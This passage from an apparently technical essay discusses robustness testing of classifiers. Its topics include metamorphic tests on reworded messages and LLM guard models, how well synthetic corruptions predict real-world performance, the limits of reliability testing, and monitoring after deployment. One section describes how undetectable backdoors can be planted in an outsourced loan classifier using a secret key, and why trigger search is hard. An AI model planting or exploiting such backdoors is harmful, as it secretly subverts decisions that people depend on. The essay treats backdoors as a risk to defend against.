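If the relation is a true requirement, each violation contains at least one wrong answer. This gives a lower limit on the error rate without any labels. Suppose a tester rewords 1,000 messages and the label changes for 200 of them. At least 200 of the 2,000 answers are then wrong, or 10%. In general, if a share *v* of pairs violates the relation,

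average error rate ≥ v / 2

The check gives no matching upper limit on errors, because a classifier with no violations could still be wrong every time. It also doesn't identify which answer in a pair is wrong, as in the example of the message about the late card. Testing several rewordings can help, because a label that differs from nine others is probably the mistake, but the nine could share the same error.

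A classifier that gives every input the same label passes every invariance test, just as it passes a noise test. An earlier version of JudgeSense, since withdrawn, accidentally had this weakness because the correct answer always came first in comparisons of two answers. Most judges scored a perfect 1.000 for consistency, and so would a judge that always chose the first answer. The new version shows each pair in both orders, so such a judge is right only half the time.

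Directional tests of the form "the score must not fall" don't catch a constant classifier either. Tests with changes that must alter the answer can catch one. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* uses such changes alongside ones that must not alter the answer. For maths problems, the answer-altering changes include reversing a comparison or scaling a quantity. For the lender, raising an approved applicant's debt to €1 million should lead to a refusal.

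The argument also fails if the relation doesn't hold for the pair, and generated rewordings often change the meaning. One of Pinneri and Louizos's pairs is "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access". The guard model's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90, but the second sentence lets authorised people in, so a different score may be reasonable. They used a language model to filter out bad rewordings. On a public set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were similar enough by human ratings. The share is probably higher for sentences that a model wrote as rewordings, but this needs to be measured.

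False alarms were also common in a much larger experiment. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran 561,267 tests with 36 relations on three language models and found an average failure rate of 18%. They checked 937 violations by hand and reported a rate of about 60%, but it is unclear whether this is the share of real faults or of false alarms. Even if it is the share of real faults, about two in five of the checked violations were false alarms. The method was still useful because it found some failures that tests with labels had missed.

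People therefore have to check a sample of pairs, preferably without seeing the classifier's answers. Suppose 10% of pairs violate the relation, and reviewers find that the meaning really changed in 30 of 100 randomly chosen violations. The corrected violation rate is about 7%, with a range of roughly 6% to 8% because reviewers checked only 100 violations. Reviewers should also check some pairs that passed, because a label that stayed the same after the meaning changed may be an error.

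### Reporting violations with accuracy

Ranking models by violation rate alone can favor a less accurate one. After Pinneri and Louizos trained their guard models to treat rewordings alike, the small ShieldGemma had the lowest average rate of label changes, 6.5%, but was right on only 49.1% of a standard test set. The larger Granite Guardian had a higher rate, 9.1%, but was right on 82.9%. They also found that one training method reduced label changes partly by pushing all scores towards "safe", which lowered accuracy.

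A model with high accuracy can still violate relations that its outputs should satisfy. *From Principles to Practice* describes a satellite image classifier that had strong overall accuracy but violated a monotonicity relation about vegetation in 47.2% of 5,000 pairs. It violated three other relations at rates between 9.1% and 21.4%.

If even a modest number of inputs have labels, the clearest report is a table of both answers. Here are hypothetical results for 1,000 messages to the bank, after people have confirmed that every rewording keeps its meaning:

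| | Reworded message right | Reworded message wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 830 | 70 | 900 |
| Original wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, but 10% of the labels change, and the classifier is right on both versions of only 83% of messages. If 800 of the 1,000 messages are not complaints, a classifier that never reports a complaint is right on both versions of 80% of messages and has no violations. The bank should therefore fill in the same table for complaints alone, where the classifier that never reports a complaint gets every message wrong.

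## Whether test scores predict performance on real changes

Testers simulate noise and missing values because real examples are expensive to collect. These tests are useful only if classifiers that do well on them also do well on the changes that occur in real use. Most of the evidence comes from photographs, where researchers can compare scores on digitally altered images with scores on images taken in other conditions.

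### Accuracy beyond the clean baseline

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) reported the best-known negative result in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included the ImageNet-C corruptions and worst-case attacks. The natural ones used unmodified images, such as video frames and those in ImageNetV2, a newly collected reproduction of the ImageNet test set.

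A classifier with high clean accuracy usually does better on changed images too, so Taori and colleagues subtract the part that clean accuracy already predicts. They call the remainder effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the changed images − accuracy expected from clean accuracy

They calculated the expected accuracy by fitting a line to the results of 78 ordinary models, on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%. Suppose this line predicts 69% accuracy on the changed images for a model with 80% clean accuracy, and 83% for a model with 90%. A classifier that drops from 80% on clean images to 75% on changed ones then has an effective robustness of +6 points, and one that drops from 90% to 76% has −7. The second is still more accurate on the changed images by one point, so a buyer should probably prefer it.

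Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to worst-case attacks. Most methods for making networks robust did not help on the natural changes. Training on much more data was the main exception, but the gains were small and unreliable. One network trained on 11,000 categories gained 2.1 points, while another trained on 300 million images lost 0.2.

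The result is a little less negative than it seems, because clean accuracy predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly among ordinary models, leaving differences of only a point or two for any other score to explain. ImageNetV2 also consists of ordinary photographs, so there is no obvious reason why coping with noise should help. Robustness methods did better on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. There, a combination of two strong augmentation methods, which digitally alter the training images, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

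Networks with positive effective robustness can also have lower accuracy. On sequences of similar video frames, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points above what their clean accuracy predicted. But the ResNet-50s among them scored 8.5 points below the same network without adversarial training.

### Real snow, fog and darkness

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. The networks were trained on street scenes from German and neighbouring cities in ordinary weather. They were tested on digitally corrupted versions of such scenes, at the third of five severity levels, and on real street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow.

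| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 types | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The paper concludes from the average that researchers don't need to photograph bad conditions. That seems much too strong. Synthetic fog was a worse guide to real fog than synthetic frost was, and brightness was a poor guide to night, as expected, because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. The individual correlations are also uncertain. The paper lists 26 combinations of network parts for this dataset, and with that many networks, an observed correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true one from about 0 to 0.65.

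A larger problem is that these are correlations between raw scores. If some networks are simply better at segmentation, they will tend to score higher on both tests. Suppose clean performance has a correlation of 0.9 with the synthetic score and 0.84 with the real score, and nothing else connects the two. Their correlation would still be

0.9 × 0.84 ≈ 0.76

Clean performance is probably part of the explanation, since *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, found some correlation between clean segmentation performance and the worst score under corruption. It is less likely to be the whole explanation, because it would then have to predict performance in real snow much better than in real fog.

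The two studies don't really conflict, because they asked different questions. Taori and colleagues asked whether synthetic tests add anything to clean accuracy, mostly for new photographs of objects. Agnihotri and colleagues asked whether networks that score well under synthetic corruption also score well in bad weather, whatever the reason for the correlation. A developer choosing a network can use such a correlation even if it comes from the networks' general quality, but a clean test might then have led to the same choice with less work.

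How realistic a corruption looks doesn't show whether scores on it predict performance on real changes. The synthetic snow had the highest correlation, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks different from real snow to a person. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the middle 80% of values from real bad-weather photographs. The paper states that this checks appearance and doesn't establish that models would rank the same way in real bad weather.

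### Comparing models with a real camera

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes research on synthetic corruptions and research on real cameras as largely separate. A few recent experiments do connect them by rephotographing the same images.

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them about 202,000 times. They switched the room lights on and off and varied the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset is called ImageNet-ES. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways and tested each version on ImageNet-C and on the new photographs:

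| Changes to the fine-tuning images | ImageNet-C | Real captures |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same, plus basic colour changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| The same, plus strong digital augmentation | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Cropping, resizing and flipping, with half the images replaced by real captures | 51.8% | 55.8% |

Among the three purely digital recipes, a developer who looked only at ImageNet-C would choose strong augmentation, which did slightly worse than the others on real captures. The 1.3-point drop is too small to show that augmentation does harm, but a gain of almost six points on the synthetic test produced no gain with the camera. Training on real captures did help, though those captures came from the same room and camera as the test images.

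Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, probably the most useful comparison so far. They tested 44 classifiers, from AlexNet to networks with billions of parameters, on nine synthetic corruptions, the screen photographs and ImageNet-ES-Diverse, which contains photographs of printed pictures under six kinds of lighting (*Measurement Plasticity*, 2025).

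Wei and colleagues tried to predict each classifier's accuracy on the real photographs from its clean accuracy, with and without its synthetic results. They fitted the prediction on nine groups of related classifiers and checked it on the tenth, leaving out each group once. Predictions from clean accuracy alone had an average error of 4.87 percentage points for the screen photographs and 6.62 for the prints. Adding the synthetic results reduced the errors to 2.69 and 3.03.

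Unlike the segmentation study, this comparison measures whether synthetic results improve on a prediction that already uses clean accuracy. Some of the improvement may come from the classifiers' confidence on clean images, which the second prediction also used. The figures cover only the milder camera settings, the 95 of 216 at which the classifiers averaged at least 40% accuracy.

The two camera studies are consistent if synthetic scores help to compare models not tuned for the synthetic test. The 44 classifiers came from many sources and differed in many ways. Baek and colleagues' third network had been trained on digital alterations, which raised its score on a test that also used them.

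Synthetic tests can still pick the wrong system if they leave out an important part of the real condition. Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, compared two learned systems, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, that work out a camera's path from its video. These aren't classifiers, but the choice between them is similar. With simple image changes such as noise and contrast, DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 comparisons. With effects that mostly took the depth of the scene into account, such as fog that thickens with distance, DROID-SLAM won all 33. The researchers then compared combined effects with real drives:

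| Condition | DROID-SLAM's advantage, synthetic | DROID-SLAM's advantage, real |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 17.96 m | 16.40 m |
| Fog (real drive: winter morning) | 2.27 m | 5.15 m |
| Evening light | 5.51 m | −10.85 m |

The system that did better on the synthetic test also did better on the real drive in two of three conditions. This is weak evidence, because coin tosses would get at least two of three right half the time. Each condition also had only one real drive, on a different route from the synthetic test. The evening result is still a useful warning, because changing brightness and contrast leaves out headlights, uneven lighting, sensor noise and the blur from longer exposures.

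*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) found better agreement between synthetic and real results for four models that detect road debris in drone images. The same model came first in all 10,000 random resamplings of both the real and the synthetic data. The order of the other three was less certain, and the full synthetic order matched the real one in 71% of the smaller subsets tested. A synthetic test therefore seems good enough to eliminate clearly weaker models, but choosing between two close candidates requires real images.

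### Corruptions that the network has already seen

A score on synthetic corruptions is harder to interpret if the network was trained on images with the same corruptions. ImageNet consists mostly of clean photographs, so noise and blur were new to networks trained only on it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that such corruptions are no longer new to networks trained on images from the web. They searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images, and easily found pictures that resembled ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital effects.

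The researchers built a replacement for ImageNet-C with six distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, one covers it with stickers, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, the new benchmark is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from it. The 58 models tested scored lower on the new benchmark than on ImageNet-C, and their scores varied more.

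Lower scores alone don't prove that the distortions are unfamiliar, because a distortion can also make images harder to classify by removing information from them. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large network on images with the new distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, while clean accuracy hardly changed. The distorted images evidently still contained enough information for the network to classify most of them. The gains of about 35 and 43 points also indicate how much exposure to a distortion can improve accuracy.

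To compare people with the models, Li and colleagues ran 11,400 trials in which 19 students looked at an image for 2.5 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions. They were far ahead on stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares, but people did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Comparing the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people favours the models a little. Exposure to familiar corruptions therefore can't fully explain why modern networks are more robust, because the best ones also handle distortions they have probably never seen.

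Exposure to more kinds of image may also explain some of the benefit that Taori and colleagues found from larger training sets, because fewer test images would then be unlike the training images.

Training on the kinds of corruption used in a test often helps someone who deploys a classifier. If a factory camera produces grainy images and the network learned from millions of grainy images, its high score on noise reflects a real ability. That score doesn't show that the network will do as well on a fault absent from web images, such as a cracked lens cover. LAION-C scores don't show this either, because the benchmark uses distortions such as added stickers, which factory cameras don't produce. Its wide spread of scores separates models more clearly, but this doesn't establish that the same models would perform best on real photographs.

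### Finding the images that will fail

When only a few real tests are possible, synthetic tests can also help select the inputs most likely to fail. Wei and colleagues tried this with 500 images. For each classifier, they took the images it labelled correctly when clean and applied 18 synthetic changes (nine corruptions at two severities). They ranked the images by the average probability the classifier gave to the correct label, from lowest to highest, then checked which ones failed when photographed.

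Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 clean images correctly but would fail on 100 of them in a mild screen photograph. A tester who photographs 200 chosen at random would find about 20 of those failures. Choosing the images with the lowest confidence when clean would find 58, and choosing by the synthetic average would find 67. For prints, these two methods would find 36 and 45. Clean confidence therefore gives most of the advantage over random choice without any synthetic test, but using the corruptions finds about nine more of every 100 failures for both screen photographs and prints.

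The ranking depends on how the classifier handles each image. When Wei and colleagues gave each image the score of another image from the same category, the AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 for screens and from 0.80 to 0.58 for prints, not far above the 0.5 of a random ranking. Testers should therefore store each image's result as well as the average accuracy.

In the most extreme camera settings, the synthetic ranking was nearly useless, with an AUC of 0.58 for screens and 0.51 for prints. Even a perfect ranking helps little when most images fail. If 900 of 1,000 images fail, the best possible choice of 200 finds 22% of the failures, compared with about 20% for a random choice.

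Models may make different kinds of mistakes on synthetic and real images even when their ranking stays the same. In the drone study, all four models falsely reported debris more often on synthetic images than on real ones. A tester who used the synthetic results to decide which errors to fix might spend too much effort on false alarms.

### Forecasting accuracy in service

Ranking models correctly is much easier than forecasting their accuracy. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) measures the two separately, using rank correlation for the order of the models and average absolute difference for their scores. If three models score 90%, 85% and 80% on real images and 70%, 65% and 60% on synthetic ones, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, but the average difference is 20 points, so the synthetic scores are poor forecasts of accuracy on real images.

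All four models in the drone study scored lower on synthetic images than on real ones, but they ranked in the same order on both. Thomas and colleagues found that none of their synthetic settings predicted the absolute error on real drives.

Real conditions can vary so much that no single score could describe them. Baek and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 86.3% of the original pictures correctly. With the room lights on, its accuracy on the photographs was about 79% at the best camera settings, 34% with automatic exposure and under 5% at the worst settings. Changing the settings affected accuracy more than changing the network did. A small EfficientNet reached 83.8% at its best settings, while a network more than 100 times larger reached 79.1% with automatic exposure. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires knowing how the camera will be set, which a corruption benchmark doesn't show.

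Wei and colleagues predicted accuracy on real photographs with errors of about three points, but only by learning the relation between synthetic and real scores from other classifiers whose accuracy on the real photographs was already known. A company with such results for a dozen earlier models could do the same for a new one, as long as the camera and the conditions stayed similar. Even then, with errors of three points, predictions of 70% and 72% wouldn't show which of two models was better. The synthetic results also didn't reliably improve predictions of how often a classifier would be confidently wrong, which may be the figure a safety engineer needs most.

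### The missing evidence for tables

For tabular classifiers such as the loan model, no study seems to have checked whether tests with noise or missing features predict performance in use. Researchers have run both kinds of evaluation, but separately. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compares TabPFN v2, a pretrained network for tables, with other models, including tree-based ones. It removes features at random, following TabFSBench, and also uses real shifts in data about hospital readmissions, diabetes and colleges. The natural next step is to check whether the models that perform best with missing features also perform best under real shifts.

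Other researchers study changes over time. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) trains models on older records and tests them on newer ones. *Drift Happens* (2026) compares families of neural networks under real drift for several types of data, and notes that earlier studies usually covered either one design on many datasets or a few designs on one dataset. Adding the perturbation tests to a comparison like this would take fairly little extra work, since the models already exist.

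A lender could check this on a small scale with its own records. It would train ten different models on applications up to the end of 2023, rank them by accuracy when debt figures are noisy and incomes are missing, and compare that ranking with their ranking by accuracy on loans from 2024. With ten models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The lender should also check whether the noise test predicts the 2024 ranking any better than clean accuracy does. The comparison would leave out refused applicants, because nobody learns whether they would have repaid a loan.

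Test scores may well predict performance on real changes less reliably for loans than for photographs. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after the light changes, and noise testing relies on a similar assumption, that the correct loan decision stays the same when an applicant's debt is slightly misrecorded. In a recession, however, people with the same income and debt as last year's borrowers default more often. The correct decision for them may change even though every feature is accurate, and adding noise to last year's applications can't simulate that.

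## What a passed test allows one to claim about a deployed system

A lender who reports after a noise test that "the classifier is robust" is claiming something nobody measured. An accurate report takes more words. For the loan classifier it could read like this (the counts are hypothetical):

The tester took a random sample of 5,000 applications from January to June 2026 that included a debt figure. Staff decide applications without one. The tester added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.154 to each debt figure once, redrawing the noise if the resulting debt was below −1.5. Where the income was missing, the software used 0, the training mean. The noise changed 200 decisions of classifier version 1.0, which approves scores above 0.5. With 95% confidence, this noise changes fewer than 4.5% of version 1.0's decisions on applications from those months that include a debt figure.

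The 95% confidence level means that if the tester repeated the whole procedure with new samples, the bound would be too low at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that 95% of decisions are correct. The report doesn't cover correctness at all, since a changed decision may be better than the original one.

When correct labels are available, Mu and Lim recommend reporting the probability that the classifier correctly labels a random input after a random perturbation. The share of inputs that stay within a tolerance also depends on the tolerance and the significance level of the test on each input, so reports with different settings are hard to compare. The report should still list very fragile inputs, because the average does not show them.

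Other tests need equally careful wording:

| Result | Supported claim | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| No flips in 1,000 noise draws on one applicant | With 95% confidence, this noise flips this applicant's decision less than 0.3% of the time | Noise can't affect this applicant |
| A gradient search finds no counterexample | This search, with these settings, found none | No counterexample exists |
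| A solver proves that the score never falls as income rises | This network's score never falls over the stated range of incomes, with debt fixed | A raise never hurts an applicant |
| No label changes in 1,000 random rewordings, one per message | With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of such rewordings change the label | The labels are correct |

### Failure rates too low to test

Suppose the lender wants to show, with 95% confidence, that noise changes fewer than one decision in a million. By the 3/n rule, the tester needs about three million independent tests with no changed decisions. If one decision changes, the tester needs about 4.7 million tests in total. Even a classifier with half the permitted rate of changed decisions would fail the three-million-test version 78% of the time, because at least one decision would change.

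Running a small network three million times takes very little time, but the tests have to be independent. Repeatedly adding noise to the same few thousand applicants doesn't count as three million tests of the population. At 10,000 applications a month, the lender would need 25 years to collect three million. If the claim is about wrong decisions rather than changed ones, someone also has to judge every answer, which takes 25,000 hours at 30 seconds each.

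Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through the same problem for aircraft software at NASA. One failure in a million may sound safe, but a vehicle's image classifier that runs ten times a second handles 360,000 images in ten hours. If failures are independent, there is a 30% chance of at least one in that time. (Consecutive images are similar, so real failures would come in clusters and the chance would be somewhat lower.)

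Aircraft requirements are far stricter. Butler and Finelli take a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. A tester running one copy of the system would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure, and one running 10,000 copies would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli find an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 16 days. A loan classifier is closer to that exception than an autopilot is, provided the lender can find enough realistic applications to test it on.

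Passing a long test also supports less optimism about the future than one might think. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a period t₀ without failure. The probability of no failure during a further period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After three million successful tests, the chance that the next million also succeed is 75%, and the chance that the next three million do is only 50%. An observer who already had good reasons for confidence can reach a higher figure, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the test.

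Computers have become much faster since then. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that simulation allows far longer tests, but point out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test software is correct and judges the answers correctly. In a noise test, the main doubt is usually the noise distribution. If the test uses Gaussian noise, more draws will not show whether the real noise follows a different distribution. For example, an error of more than five standard deviations in one direction occurs about once in 3.5 million draws of Gaussian noise, but about once in 2,400 draws of Laplace noise with the same standard deviation.

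Littlewood and Strigini also argue that the lowest failure rate testing can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. They reject the single limit for all systems, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that other writers had attributed to them.

### Networks that pass the same test

A test report has to identify the exact weights tested, because two networks from the same training procedure can behave differently in conditions that nobody tested. D'Amour and colleagues found this in their 50 image classifiers, which varied widely on pixelated photographs, and in networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They repeated the final stage of training the eye-disease network ten times, changing only the random seed. The ten networks' AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the usual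 test set, and the smaller number of photographs from that camera was unlikely to explain all of the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two of the networks gave similarly accurate risk estimates for every familiar camera but clearly different ones for the new camera.

Two networks can be equally accurate under new conditions and still label many inputs differently, so replacing one with the other can change a deployed system's outputs without changing its accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues also tested their 50 classifiers on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows everyday objects in unusual positions and places. Average accuracy was 25.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. On average, two of these networks gave different labels to 50.9% of the photographs, compared with 24.5% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of this increase is inevitable, because two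 networks that are usually wrong can give many different wrong labels.

A lender can find gaps in its tests by training ten networks with different seeds and comparing their decisions on unusual applications. Where the networks disagree, the training data don't determine what the classifier should do, and a test report on one network gives little reason to trust the others. The lender learns less from agreement, because all ten may make the same mistake.

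### Test inputs and real inputs

The average flip rate depends on who applies. Under income noise of 0.2, the three applicants with incomes of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2 had flip rates of 40.1%, 10.6% and 0.1%. Counting them equally gives an average of 16.9%. If the real shares of such applicants are 60%, 30% and 10%, the flip rate in use is about 27%. If they are 10%, 30% and 60%, it is about 7%. The classifier and the noise are the same in all three cases, so the difference comes only from the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use.

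Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, build a reliability estimate around this profile. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often the classifier gives a wrong label within each one, and weight the results:

failure rate in use = sum over cells of (share of use × failure rate in the cell)

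On CIFAR-10, the ordinary test error was 8.5% and the new estimate was 23.4%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the figures were 2.35% and 3.65%.

The new estimate also adds perturbations to the images, so these differences don't come from the profile alone. Weighting the cells by the profile hardly changed the CIFAR-10 estimate, which is 23.8% unweighted, but it reduced the MNIST estimate from 10.7% to 3.65%. Zhao and colleagues also took the profile from the datasets and examined only the most common cells, so their figures don't measure how badly a test set can misrepresent real use. They warn that this mismatch is common, because developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of input when they don't yet know how people will use the system.

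The same problem affects anyone who buys a classifier with its test report. A bank whose customers are older or poorer than the people in the developer's test data can't rely on the developer's average flip rate. If the report gives a flip rate for each income group, the bank can reweight the groups to match its own applicants without labeling data or running new tests. Reweighting fails for groups that were absent from the test, and it assumes that applicants within a group are similar to the people tested in that group.

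The profile also helps decide which failures to fix first. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that searches that ignore the profile waste much of their effort on failures users will rarely encounter.

### Noise and missing values together

A classifier can pass a noise test and a missing-value test and still fail when both problems occur at once. For example, an applicant with an income of 0.8 and a below-average debt of −0.6 has a score of 2.2. Noise of 0.154 in the debt practically never leads to a refusal, because the debt would have to rise by 1.7. If her income is missing and the software fills in 0, her score is 0.6 and she still gets the loan. But with her income missing, a rise of only 0.1 in the recorded debt leads to a refusal, and that happens in 26% of noise draws.

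A classifier can also have a lower flip rate under noise and a missing feature together than under noise alone. The applicant with an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.6 has a flip rate of 10.6% under income noise of 0.2. If her debt is missing and the software fills in 0, her score rises from 1.0 to 1.6. Her income would then have to fall by 0.55 instead of 0.25 before the classifier refused her the loan, so the flip rate drops to 0.3%. The decision is more stable because the classifier no longer has the debt figure that made the case close. It would be just as stable for an applicant with the same income and a true debt of 2, whom the classifier would refuse if it had her debt figure. A low flip rate on incomplete applications can therefore mean that the classifier is consistently wrong, so the tester should also compare its decisions on them with those it makes on the complete applications.

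There are usually too many combinations of missing features and noise levels to require a test of each one. For a classifier with 30 features, testing each of the 60 or so removals at four noise levels gives 240 settings per applicant. The lender can drop combinations that never reach the classifier, such as a bureau outage that sends the application to staff, and concentrate on those that are common in its logs. The tester should add noise only to reported values, since a value substituted for a missing one, such as the training mean, has no measurement error.

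### Inputs that someone has chosen

Random tests estimate how often random changes to the input alter a decision, but not how often an attacker could alter it, because an attacker who finds one damaging change can use it every time. The noise-trained network that Zhang and colleagues tested did well under mild random noise and failed completely under the strongest attack. Only worst-case search and proof address that threat, and only for the set of changes they cover.

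A weakness is even harder to find if somebody built it in on purpose. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a classifier's behavior only when an input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the trigger consists of 20 yes/no details, so that about one application in a million contains it by chance. A tester who tries 10,000 random applications has less than a 1% chance of including one with the trigger.

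*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on held-out applications and finds nothing wrong. But the company could sell approvals, because it has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing it, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount.

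Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors can be practically impossible to detect. One proof covers any classifier, when the bank can only submit inputs and read the answers. Even if the bank also had the original classifier, it would have no feasible way to find an input on which the original and the backdoored version differ. The other proof covers certain training methods, and there the bank couldn't feasibly detect the backdoor even with all the weights and the training data. Both proofs rely on standard assumptions that some mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. The second doesn't cover most training methods in use today, and a careless attacker may plant a backdoor that is easy to find. Still, they seem right to conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor, whatever the tests show.

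This also limits what anyone can certify. In the worst case, a backdoored classifier has a damaging change near every input, and no efficient method can distinguish it from a classifier with no such changes.

Certifying robustness means checking that one condition holds for all the perturbed inputs in a set. Finding a backdoor trigger means searching for a pattern such that every input containing it gets the attacker's label. Wurm, whose 2026 paper includes the result on the difficulty of checking monotonicity, proves that if each part of the pattern comes from a fixed list of values, finding a trigger is one level harder than certifying robustness in the standard ranking of such problems. Unless two levels of that ranking turn out to be equal, which most researchers doubt, no method can always find triggers with a manageable number of calls to a robustness checker. The number of patterns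 to check grows from 512 for a black-and-white patch of 3 × 3 pixels to 2¹⁰⁰ for one of 10 × 10 pixels.

The two results are independent. Wurm's is about the hardest networks to check, so a particular network may be easy, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can deliberately produce networks that are hard to check. Wurm also suggests that some existing scanners raise false alarms because they let pixel values vary continuously, so they may report a "trigger" with values that no real patch could have.

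Since detection can fail, prevention is more useful. A small credit model takes little computing power to train, so the lender can do it in-house with its own random seeds. If the lender needs an outside company for the computing power, that company could in principle prove that it ran the agreed training procedure, but the lender would also have to control the random numbers, because some backdoors can be planted by tampering with those alone. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a little extra training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Adding noise to each application before the decision can disable one, but only if the lender has a good idea of how large the attacker's changes are. Rounding the requested amount would defeat the trigger in their example, but an attacker who expected this would use another field.

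### What to record in use

Many of these gaps are easier to see after release if the lender keeps a record of each decision. The record should include the raw application, which fields were missing and the values the software filled in, the score, the threshold, the classifier version and any correction by staff. The lender should keep the score even when the decision looks routine, because a growing share of scores near 0.5 means that noise will change more decisions.

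The tester can repeat the noise test every month on that month's applications, because measuring the flip rate doesn't require correct labels. With 10,000 applications and one draw each, a flip rate of 4% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so a rise to 5% would stand out. The noise model also needs checking, which staff can do by comparing 200 recorded debts with the true ones every quarter. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, the estimate of their standard deviation will be accurate to about 5% of its value. If the errors have doubled in size, the flip rate has probably doubled too.

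Wrong decisions take much longer to show up, because borrowers may default only after years. The lender therefore has to watch the inputs for early warning, including how often each field is missing and how incomes and debts are distributed. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the operational profile continuously from live data and adding a detector for sudden changes. The alarms should not be too sensitive. With 30 features and a 5% false alarm rate for each, a monthly check would produce an average of 1.5 false alarms a month, and staff would soon ignore them.

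### When to test again

Any change to the weights calls for a full set of tests, even if its purpose is to repair a fault. Littlewood and Strigini note in their 1993 paper that a repair can introduce a new fault with no limit on how much damage it does, and that only long use without failure gives confidence in the repair. The repair that made the loan classifier monotone changed a single weight from −3 to −2. These are its effects on two applicants when the debt has noise of 0.154:

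| Income | Debt | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.6 | Approved, flip rate 26% | Approved, flip rate near 0% |
| 2.0 | 1.45 | Refused, flip rate near 0% | Approved, flip rate 37% |

The second applicant's new score of 0.55 is close to the threshold, so her case is not evidence of a bad repair. But the old noise report is wrong for both applicants.

Other changes affect only some of the results:

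| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining, even with the same data and code | Everything |
| New approval threshold | Noise and missing-value tests; a proof that the score never falls still holds |
| New substitute for missing values | Missing-value tests, combined tests, and comparisons of blank with reported incomes |
| New data source, unit or form | Measurement of the errors, consistency checks, tests of error codes, and any test that used the old noise or missing values |
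| Compression of the network or new hardware | A comparison of scores on stored applications; everything if they differ by more than rounding, and any proof if the weights changed |
| New group of applicants | Reweighting of existing results, then new tests if the group was rare in the old sample |

The threshold is easy to overlook because changing it requires no retraining. If the lender raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, the applicant with a score of 1.0 still gets the loan, but her flip rate under the usual debt noise rises from 0.06% to 26%.

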